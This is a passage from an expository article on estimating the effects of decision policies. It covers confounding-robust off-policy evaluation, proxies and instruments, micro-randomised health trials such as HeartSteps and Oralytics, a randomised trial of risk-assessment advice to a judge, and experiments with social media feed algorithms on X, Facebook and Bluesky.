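They tested it on simulated sepsis patients, for whom prescribing antibiotics at the start was the better policy. The simulation lasted up to five steps, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. They let the hidden variable affect the first decision with a strength of Γ = 5. The method could still show that early antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the naive bound failed at 1.75. A second simulation, of children with autism who spoke very little, compared giving them a speech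 device throughout against starting with language therapy and adding the device for slow responders. In one version the second policy was worse but looked better by standard estimates. With Γ = 2, the lower bound correctly showed that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage.

These simulations were built to satisfy the one-decision assumption. Data from real patients may not satisfy it, because doctors keep noticing things they do not record, and a move to comfort care can come late. In the evening app, a counsellor who phones every Monday and changes that week's messages would violate the assumption every week. Namkoong and colleagues explain that extending the method to even a few confounded decisions leads to a much harder optimisation problem.

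Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden confounding at every decision, with no limit on the number of decisions. They bound the long-run average reward by weighting states instead of multiplying ratios over a sequence. But they assume the hidden variable is "memoryless", as it is, for example, when chance sets it afresh at each step, regardless of what happened before. In one of their simulations, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid in a hidden wind that changes independently of everything else.

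A quarrel with a stranger might be like that wind, but poverty, loneliness or chronic illness would not. Kallus and Zhou write that their condition also covers a fixed trait such as socioeconomic status. But with a trait like loneliness, the condition would hold only if the new policy changed the share of time spent in each mood by the same factor for lonely people as for everyone else, which seems unlikely. Bruns-Smith treats persistent variables as a separate and much harder problem, and considers the memoryless assumption unreasonable in many medical applications.

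Bruns-Smith also measured how much this assumption matters, using four simulations in which the hidden variable affected only the first decision. For each simulation, the table shows the estimated value of a new policy and two lower bounds. The first is from Bruns-Smith's method, which assumes the hidden variable is memoryless, and the second is from Namkoong and colleagues' method, which does not.

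| Simulation | Estimate ignoring confounding | Lower bound, memoryless variable | Lower bound, variable may persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Grid world | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

In the mountain car problem, the logging policy was worth about −18.2. The first bound is enough to show that the new policy is better, but the second is far too low to show this. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods define Γ. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds under two values of the hidden variable, while Bruns-Smith compares the odds under one value with the odds averaged over all values, which gives a smaller Γ for the same confounding. When Bruns-Smith used the same Γ for both methods, the persistent bounds improved in the first two simulations but were still useless in the last two.

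Knowing something about how a hidden variable affects outcomes can narrow the bounds. A hidden variable that affects decisions but not what happens next causes no bias, so Bruns-Smith adds a second limit on how much the variable can change the odds of each next state. With that limit set at a factor of two, the new policy in the grid world remained better than the old one even when Γ was 10.

The true value of either limit cannot be learned from the data. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the people who made the decisions, such as doctors, and reporting the value of Γ at which the conclusion would fail. Readers can then judge, for example, whether a doctor's unrecorded impressions could plausibly double the odds of a treatment. Such judgments are harder for a long program, because a value that seems modest for a single decision can leave almost any result possible.

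### Proxies for the hidden variable

If the records contain traces of the hidden variable, an analyst may be able to get a point estimate instead of only a bound. Suppose a questionnaire classifies weeks as hard or ordinary and is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds. If it marks 62 percent of weeks as hard, the true share h satisfies 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.62, so h is 70 percent. If the questionnaire is right only half of the time, it marks 50 percent of weeks as hard whatever h is, and the equation has no unique solution. At 51 percent accuracy the equation has a unique solution, but an error of one percentage point in the marked share changes h by 50 points.

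Analysts seldom know how accurate a proxy is, but a second proxy can substitute for that knowledge. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) uses the observations before and after a decision as two noisy views of the hidden state. Its method replaces the ratios in importance sampling with matrices of probabilities estimated from the records. The observation must have at least as many possible values as the hidden state, and the matrices must be invertible. This generalizes the requirement that the questionnaire do better or worse than chance. If hidden states are independent over time, as the tighter bounds above require, the earlier observation gives no information about the current state and the method fails.

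In the basic version of the model, the logging decisions depend on the hidden state but not directly on the observation. An app that chooses messages based on the mood rating violates this condition. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore add a second version, which separates the recorded state from the hidden one and requires an independent observation of the hidden part. They suggest that a doctor's written notes could be a proxy for the doctor's mood and impression of the patient.

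Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the second version on simulated medical data, with ten million trajectories of four decisions each. As hidden confounding grew stronger, ordinary importance sampling became more biased and eventually ranked the new policy above the old one, although the new one was worse. The proxy estimate stayed close to the truth. They also searched for cases less favourable to the proxy estimate. In one, the matrices were nearly impossible to invert and the proxy estimate became noisy. In another, ordinary importance sampling gave the right answer despite the confounding.

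Human habits could make the two views misleading. If someone taps "6" every evening whatever their mood, today's and tomorrow's ratings share an error unrelated to the hidden state. Ten million records are also far more than most health programs will ever have.

Bennett and colleagues instead start with a statistical model of how the hidden variable relates to the recorded states and actions. Their method can then estimate a policy's value without modelling how the variable affects rewards. In two simulations, its estimates approached the true value as the data increased, while standard methods converged to wrong values even with access to the same model. The theory assumes that the hidden variable is independent from one step to the next, but when they relaxed this assumption slightly, the error rose only gradually. For the insulin app, the analyst would need a reliable model of unrecorded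 meals, and these meals would violate the independence assumption because a large lunch makes a large dinner less likely.

### Instruments

An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing the action. Suppose the app recommends a message in a random half of weeks, and a counsellor makes the final decision. Messages go out in 80 percent of weeks with a recommendation and 30 percent of weeks without one. Good moods follow in 56 percent of weeks with a recommendation and 52 percent of weeks without one. The recommendation therefore raises the share of weeks with a message by 50 points and the share with good moods by 4 points, so the estimated effect of a message is 4/0.5 = 8 points. The analyst does not need to know why the counsellor sometimes overruled the app.

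Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend this calculation to long sequences. They replace the single outcome with the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the estimate includes later consequences. They apply the method to a company that advertises its app through online auctions. The company randomly decides whether to bid, and bidding makes a consumer more likely to be shown the ad. Rival companies' bids, which the company has no record of, also affect which ad appears and whether the consumer downloads the app.

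To be a valid instrument, the random bid must affect downloads and the consumer's later behaviour only through the display of the ad. This is plausible for an automated auction but less so for the counsellor, who might respond to a recommendation by phoning the person as well as sending the message. The estimated benefit of the message would then include the benefit of the call.

Xu and colleagues also assume that the average effect of an action does not depend on the hidden variable. The hidden-calendar example violates this assumption because messages help by 10 points in hard weeks and 5 in ordinary ones. If recommendations change the counsellor's decision more often in hard weeks, the estimate will be higher than the true average of 7.5. Their main estimator also requires a memoryless hidden variable. They propose extensions for longer memory, but these require more history or proxies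 for the hidden state.

For privacy reasons, Xu and colleagues reported results from an artificial environment fitted to the company's data, not from the data themselves. Their estimator had almost no bias there. Methods that ignored hidden confounding substantially underestimated the policy's value, and more data did not help. The environment followed the same instrumental-variable model that the estimator assumes, so the experiment could not test whether real consumers' behavior fits that model.

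One dataset may contain a good instrument, and another may contain useful proxies. Liao and colleagues develop a way to combine such sources to choose a policy for a new population, and support it with numerical experiments. The analyst has to specify which causal relationships are the same everywhere and which differ. For example, an analyst using a trial with students to choose messages for retired people would have to decide whether a message affects both groups in the same way after accounting for their recorded differences.

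## Trials that randomise single decisions

An analyst who works from old records has to make assumptions about why past decision makers acted as they did. Developers can avoid these assumptions by randomising the decisions. Most trials randomise each person once, but a micro-randomised trial randomises them at every decision point, often hundreds of times.

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, describe how micro-randomised trials help researchers develop apps that prompt people during daily life. Each prompt interrupts the user, who may become irritated and stop using the app, or may stop noticing notifications. Designers therefore want to know which prompts work, and in which situations, before they choose a policy for sending them.

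### Many coin flips for each person

Suppose the evening app flips a coin on each of 40 evenings to decide whether to send a user a message. The user will have about 20 evenings with a message and 20 without, and their job, friends and temperament will be much the same in both sets. Passing influences, such as a bad night's sleep, tend to even out as the trial adds users and evenings.

The options do not need equal probabilities. Qian and colleagues suggest giving the less burdensome options higher probabilities, so that participants get fewer interruptions. Researchers can also exclude some moments from the randomisation. If an app never sends prompts to people while they are driving, the trial provides no evidence about the effect of prompts at those times.

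### The effect of a single decision

These trials usually measure a proximal outcome, which is something the prompt should change soon afterwards, such as tomorrow's mood or the number of steps in the next half hour. The effect they estimate is called a causal excursion effect, a term that *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) introduced. For decision t it is

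E[Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0)]

The trial's policy selects the earlier actions A₁ to Aₜ₋₁, and E averages over those actions and over people. The "excursion" is a departure from that policy for one decision. Researchers can also estimate the effect separately for different contexts, such as weekdays and weekends.

Because of this averaging, the result depends on how often the trial sends messages. Suppose a message raises the chance of a fair mood by 10 percentage points if the app was silent the evening before, but by only 2 points if it sent a message then. The effect will be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points in a trial that sends messages with probability 0.3, and 5.2 points in one that sends them with probability 0.6, and both figures are correct for their own trials.

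Neither figure is the value of a policy. If messages have no other lasting effects, sending one every evening will raise the share of fair evenings by about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the 7.6 someone might expect, and sending one every other evening will raise it by 5 points. The trial showed that one more message would help under its own schedule, but a company choosing a schedule also needs to know how each message changes the response to later ones.

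The proximal outcome may also differ from the one that matters. For example, walking more after lunch does not guarantee a lasting habit of walking. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the definition to outcomes measured much later. It compares these outcomes under two departures from the trial's policy, averaging over most of the other decisions, and applies the method to the effect of activity prompts on long-term habits. The comparison is still between small departures from one trial's policy.

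### HeartSteps

The first HeartSteps trial is the standard example of this design. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports on 44 adults who used the app for six weeks. A later paper, *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, gives the number as 37. The app made a random choice up to five times a day, at times the user had selected, so each person had up to 210 decision points.

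The app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise sent nothing. Half of the suggestions were for a walk of two to five minutes, and the rest were "antisedentary" suggestions for one or two minutes of movement. The app tailored the content to the person's situation and sent nothing if, for example, its sensors showed that they were already walking. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. The table shows the effects compared with sending no suggestion.

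| Type of suggestion | Average effect over six weeks | Effect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either type | 35 more steps (14%), p = 0.06 | 167 more steps (66%), p < 0.01 |
| Walking | 59 more steps (24%), p = 0.02 | 271 more steps (107%), p < 0.01 |
| Antisedentary | No detectable effect | Not given separately |

The average effect across both types of suggestion narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, but the evidence for walking suggestions is stronger. Antisedentary suggestions may have failed to get people moving, or they may have prompted movements, such as stretching, that a step counter largely misses. Walking suggestions may also have led people to take some walks earlier. Someone who is prompted at noon and walks then instead of at 2 p.m. adds steps to the half hour after the prompt but none to the day's total.

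The effect fell sharply during the trial. If it fell in a straight line from 167 steps and averaged 35 over the six weeks, it would have reached zero after about four weeks and been negative after that. Suggestions late in the trial may have discouraged walking, or the decline may not have been linear. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) examines this question with minute-by-minute step counts, as well as whether the response depends on the day of the week or on how long someone has been sitting.

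Researchers expected some decline because people get used to notifications. The app was still randomising suggestions, so the trial supports a causal claim about the suggestions in each week. Habituation is a likely explanation for the decline, but a change in the weather or in people's routines could have contributed, because the trial did not randomise how long people had been using the app. Whatever the cause, a policy based on the six-week average would send too many suggestions in the later weeks.

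### Trials in which the policy learns

The first HeartSteps trial used fixed probabilities, so it tested suggestions that a learned policy might later send. The next deployments used an algorithm that learned while it ran. Gazi and colleagues explain that the algorithm's designers used data from the first trial to choose its inputs and starting estimates. Researchers have also tested learning algorithms in programs for chronic pain, weight loss, taking medication and reducing cannabis use.

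*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such program, Oralytics, which encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app that decided twice a day, for 70 days, whether to send a prompt before their usual brushing time. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 for analysis.

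The algorithm used the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before to estimate how much a prompt would help. It used a variant of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. If there is a 70 percent chance, based on the data, that a prompt would help, the algorithm sends one about 70 percent of the time. Each Sunday it updated its estimates using data from everyone in the trial.

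Analysts can still estimate causal effects when such an algorithm is used, because it makes its decisions partly at random. But it sends more prompts in situations where they seem to work, so an analyst has to adjust for the situation or weight by the recorded propensities, as in the earlier example of hard and ordinary weeks.

Software faults can make those recorded propensities wrong. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Oralytics participants received blank schedules early in the trial because one part of the system did not wait long enough for another. In a similar trial called MiWaves, a mismatch in the list of active participants led the system to give one person the option meant for another. Both trials had backup procedures for some faults, including choosing each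 action with probability 0.5. The propensities remain known when a random backup replaces the learned policy, provided that the team records when the backup was used.

### Why pooling makes users dependent

Each Oralytics participant provided data from only 140 brushing decisions, which is little data for learning a separate policy. The team therefore pooled everyone's data, despite the risk of a policy that suits only the average user. When Trella and colleagues simulated the trial again, simulated participants averaged 69.7 seconds on the brushing measure with pooling and 69.4 seconds without it.

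Pooling also creates a statistical problem because it makes users' recorded histories dependent on one another, even if their potential outcomes are independent. Suppose several early users of the evening app happen to have good weeks after receiving messages. The algorithm will then send more messages to everyone else, so the early users' luck will affect what happens to people they have never met.

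Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) prove in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* that standard methods can then underestimate the uncertainty of a result. Even a very small dependence between users can matter. If the results of any two users in a group of 100 have a correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the group's average is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99, times what it would be if the results were independent. A 95 percent confidence interval that assumes independence would contain the true value only about 84 percent of the time.

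Zhang and colleagues propose a correction, the adaptive sandwich estimator, that treats the learned policy's settings as estimates with their own errors. It calculates how errors in those settings would change the actions later users receive and, through those actions, the estimated effect. It then adds this uncertainty to the usual uncertainty. The correction changes the margin of error but not the estimated effect.

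The method does not require the algorithm's model of people to be correct, which is useful because designers often choose a simple model when data are scarce. But the policy at each decision point must converge to a fixed "target policy" as the number of users grows. The excursion effect is then an average over histories under these target policies, which may differ from week to week. With enough users, two runs of the trial would produce similar policies, so a single run can support conclusions about both.

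Not every algorithm meets this condition. Gazi and colleagues warn that when standard Thompson sampling pools data and uses an incorrect model, a user's policy may never settle, however many people join. A tiny change in the estimates can switch an action from unlikely to likely. The Oralytics team replaced its sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, so that small changes in the estimates produce small changes in the action probabilities.

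### Testing for personalisation

Developers often describe learning algorithms as personalised. In the later HeartSteps data, the algorithm's forecasts for some users stayed positive for weeks, as if it had learned that suggestions helped them. For others, the forecasts were consistently higher in one situation than another. However, the algorithm bases each forecast on all the data so far, so a few chance walks early on can affect the forecasts for a long time and produce patterns that look like personalisation.

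*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) developed a test for this, using up to 90 days of data from 91 users with mildly raised blood pressure. The app had sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 for a week, then run a separate learning algorithm for each user. The test fits a model of each user's step counts and removes the supposed effect from it, for instance by making suggestions useless in every situation. It then reruns the algorithm 500 times on data simulated from the altered model and counts how often patterns as striking as those in the real data appear by chance.

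A user counted as showing a pattern if the pattern held on at least 90 percent of days. The number of users varies between analyses because Ghosh and colleagues left out those with too little suitable data.

| Pattern in the forecasts | Users showing it | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions nearly always help, or nearly always do not | 18 of 63 | About 20% of simulated trials had a more extreme count |
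| Suggestions nearly always help | 17 of 63 | No simulated trial had as many |
| The benefit depends on how variable the user's recent activity is | 39 of 60 | No simulated trial had as many |
| The benefit depends on whether the user is at home or work | 7 of 12 | No simulated trial had as many |
| The benefit depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Simulated trials had more |

The top two rows differ because the algorithm often wrongly concluded that suggestions did not help when the simulation made them useless. Only one real user showed that pattern, fewer than in any simulated trial. Ghosh and colleagues looked at the two directions separately only after the combined test failed to rule out chance, so the stronger result needs confirmation in new data. They also tested the 18 users individually, and for 13 of them chance was an unlikely explanation.

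Even the result for the 17 users is weak evidence of personalisation. It contradicts the assumption that suggestions never help, but if they helped everyone equally, always sending them would work just as well. The results for activity and location are more relevant because they suggest that the algorithm learned to treat the same person differently in different situations. The team had also expected recent app use to matter, and the test gave them a reason to reconsider how they measured it.

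The test relies on the model of step counts, which assumes that the effect of a suggestion in a given situation stays constant over time. The first HeartSteps trial gives some reason to doubt this. The test also does not measure whether people walked more than they would have under a simpler policy, since an algorithm can detect a real difference between situations that is too small to matter.

Trella and colleagues applied the same test to 16 situations in Oralytics. It supported the conclusion that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also supported the conclusion that prompts did not help in the morning when someone had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. For people who had been brushing poorly, had received more prompts and had not opened the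 app, the algorithm's forecasts for the morning rose similarly during the trial, but simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced equally large rises.

### Randomising advice to a judge

Where it would be illegal or unethical to let a machine make the decision, researchers can still randomise whether the human decision maker receives its advice. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed it first, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the interim data.

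The trial covered hearings at which a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released before trial or can sign a bond instead. The Public Safety Assessment, a statistical tool, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, consisting of age and facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

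| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signed bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it (standard error 2.0). The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the advice led to more cash bail in some cases and less in others. The judge still went against the advice in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, usually by being more lenient.

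To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to account for missing outcomes. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after signing a bond. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge required cash from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signed bond, or allowed a signed bond for someone who caused trouble.

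Suppose 70 of every 100 people would cause no trouble on a signed bond, though researchers don't know this number. Without advice, the judge gives signed bonds to 75 people, of whom 58 cause no trouble and 17 do. The judge has therefore required cash from 12 people unnecessarily (70 − 58), making 29 errors in total (12 + 17). With advice, 60 of the 75 cause no trouble and 15 do, making 25 errors (10 + 15), so the advice prevents four errors per 100 cases. If the unknown number were 65 instead of 70, both totals would fall by five and the difference would still be four. Randomisation makes the unknown number the same on average in both groups, so researchers can estimate the difference without knowing it.

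In the real data, the advice did not significantly change the error rate. Following the tool's recommendations automatically would probably have been worse, because it would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. The tool never made the decisions in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates for this comparison. Their definition of an error leaves out other things a judge may consider, such as the harm a short time in jail can do to someone's job or family.

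The judge's discretion is part of the effect this trial measures. The design assumes that arrested people did not know whether the judge had the advice, so the advice could affect them only by changing the judge's decision. How much good an accurate tool can do, or how much harm a poor one can do, therefore depends on how often the judge follows it. The result might differ with another judge, or under a rule that required judges to give written reasons for departing from a recommendation.

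The judge may also have learned from the tool. A judge who sees its scores in half of all cases might start to give the facts the tool uses more weight in the other half, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike and hide part of the effect. Randomising whole courts would reduce this problem but require many more courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also identifies large gaps in knowledge of how judges differ in their response.

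## Trials that assign people to whole policies

Researchers can estimate the effect of a policy that runs for months, rather than of one more message, by randomly assigning each person to one policy for the whole trial. If half of the evening app's users get the learned policy for three months and the other half get no messages, the difference in average mood at the end estimates the policy's effect, including effects that accumulated over the three months. It does not show which messages mattered, and it is specific to the baseline, people and months of that trial.

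Each person in these trials supplies one comparison instead of hundreds, so the trials need many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5 percent level, a trial with two groups needs about 16/d² people in each. That is about 1,100 per group for an effect of 0.12 and nearly 18,000 for an effect of 0.03. Also measuring the outcome before the trial starts reduces both numbers.

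Some people also ignore their assignment. Suppose only 60 percent of those assigned to the app turn on its notifications, and the assigned group has 6 percentage points more fair evenings than the other group. The 6 points are the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the app. Using the assignment as an instrument gives an effect of 6/0.6, or 10 points, among those who turn the notifications on. A health service deciding whether to offer the app needs the 6-point figure, but the 10-point figure is more useful to a person who intends to use it.

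### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) used this choice to run a trial without the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

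At the start, 76 percent of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The trial therefore tested the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the other 3,759. The table shows some of the raw results as percentages.

| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
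|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved the index an estimated 0.02 in the same direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment that turned the algorithm off was three times as large as the one that turned it on, so it would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions. Neither switch changed which party people identified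 with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt about their own party than the other).

About 85 percent of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The 0.12 is an intention-to-treat effect, and Gauthier and colleagues report very similar estimates for people who complied. The sample was too small for reliable comparisons between political groups, but Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

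### Why turning an algorithm off can miss its effect

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, conservative posts 20 percent more often, and posts from news organisations 58 percent less often. Participants who were switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Those who were switched to the chronological feed kept following the accounts they already followed.

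One comparison separates the effect of followed accounts from the effect of ranking. At the end of the trial, the extension also captured the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithmic feed. Those feeds had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The difference came from the accounts people had followed, because the algorithm does not choose the posts in a chronological feed. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

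Suppose a person's opinions depend only on the accounts they follow, and the algorithm leads new users to follow ten activists in their first month. Turning it on for someone who has never used it takes them from zero activists to ten, and they still follow all ten if it is turned off a year later. The "off" trial would correctly show that another seven weeks of ranking made no difference, but not that the algorithm never had an effect. This is path dependence, in which a policy's effect depends on the policies a person has already experienced. A regulator needs the "off" result to predict what would happen if X removed the algorithm for its present users. The "on" result is more relevant to people who are about to join.

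The trial randomised the feed, which affected the new accounts people followed, but it did not separately randomise whom they followed. Other evidence suggests that following accounts can change opinions. A field experiment, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), used quizzes with rewards to get young adults in the United States to follow progressive-minded video creators, and their policy attitudes moved to the left.

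The asymmetry may instead arise because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who did were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the two samples to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to new content. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning new users their first feed and later switching a random half of each group to the other.

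The figure of 0.12 may also be too high. Studies with around 600 people per group can detect only fairly large effects, so their statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. In the published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a trial on Bluesky, one referee observed that field studies of algorithms and attitudes usually find effects well under 0.10. As an example of a relatively large effect, the referee cited 0.03 to 0.06 on affective polarisation in a sample of 17,635. Opinions about current events may be easier to change than feelings about parties, which would be a reason to expect a larger effect on X.

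### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known earlier trial tested the effect of turning the feed algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They moved a random group of consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

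This result is consistent with the one from X if people keep following the same accounts when their feed changes. Almost everyone in the Meta trial had presumably used an algorithmic feed for years, so the trial could not measure the effects of that use. The trial also changed both the content of the feed and the time people spent looking at it, and the effects of these changes may have partly offset each other.

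One dispute about the trial concerns its control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to Facebook's feed around the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues calculated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the trial.

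The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 units of such content, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 percent, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation could make the true effect of the changes larger than the measured drop.

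More is known about twelve of the measures because a leaked memo from a congressional committee described them. Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, explains in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* that one type reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so 60 percent confidence led to a 60 percent reduction. Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on November 30 and withdrew several other measures in December. The trial ran from September 24 to December 23, so its control group's policy changed during the trial.

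Jackson reports that the trial's researchers stand by their process and results and had already cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have led to different results. The argument has since widened to whether the research was independent. Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academics had the final say over the writing, according to Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Two of the trial's researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected a claim that such research had given industry partners control over how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly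 mentioned the emergency measures.

Random assignment still makes the trial a fair comparison between a chronological feed and whatever Facebook was showing people that autumn. But the trial cannot support a general claim that Facebook's algorithm reduces exposure to misinformation, because the baseline included temporary measures designed to reduce it. The measures' effect on the attitude result is harder to determine. Without them, the algorithmic group would have seen more untrustworthy news, which might have made the two groups' experiences more alike. Munger adds in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the experiment, because Instagram switched to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

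### Feeds that researchers build themselves

Researchers can avoid a shifting control group by running both policies themselves. Bluesky allows outsiders to build feeds, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial there that randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Users of the engagement feed saw their networks as more hostile, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. Because the researchers wrote the engagement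 algorithm, the result applies to X or Facebook only to the extent that those platforms' algorithms resemble it.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead changed the feeds of existing platforms. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top 30 to 50 items in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The trial randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted posts bridging political divides or one that added news from reliable outlets. The trial lasted about six months, and the analysis includes 9,386 people.

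Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of how warmly people feel about each party. Participants also spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Stray and colleagues report that *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an earlier trial with a similar extension, found a change of 2.1 degrees on X after ten days. So a new policy can still change people's attitudes after years of exposure to an old one, even if removing the old one does not.

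The extension worked only on desktop computers, and of the 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis left out those who removed it within a week or answered no survey. If an alternative feed had driven away the most partisan users, the remaining users would look less polarised even if nobody had changed their mind. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would respond to it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) likewise finds that chronological feeds affect the segregation of debate in a way that trials on individuals cannot detect. The next section discusses this problem.

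### Chatbots: assigned conditions and chosen use

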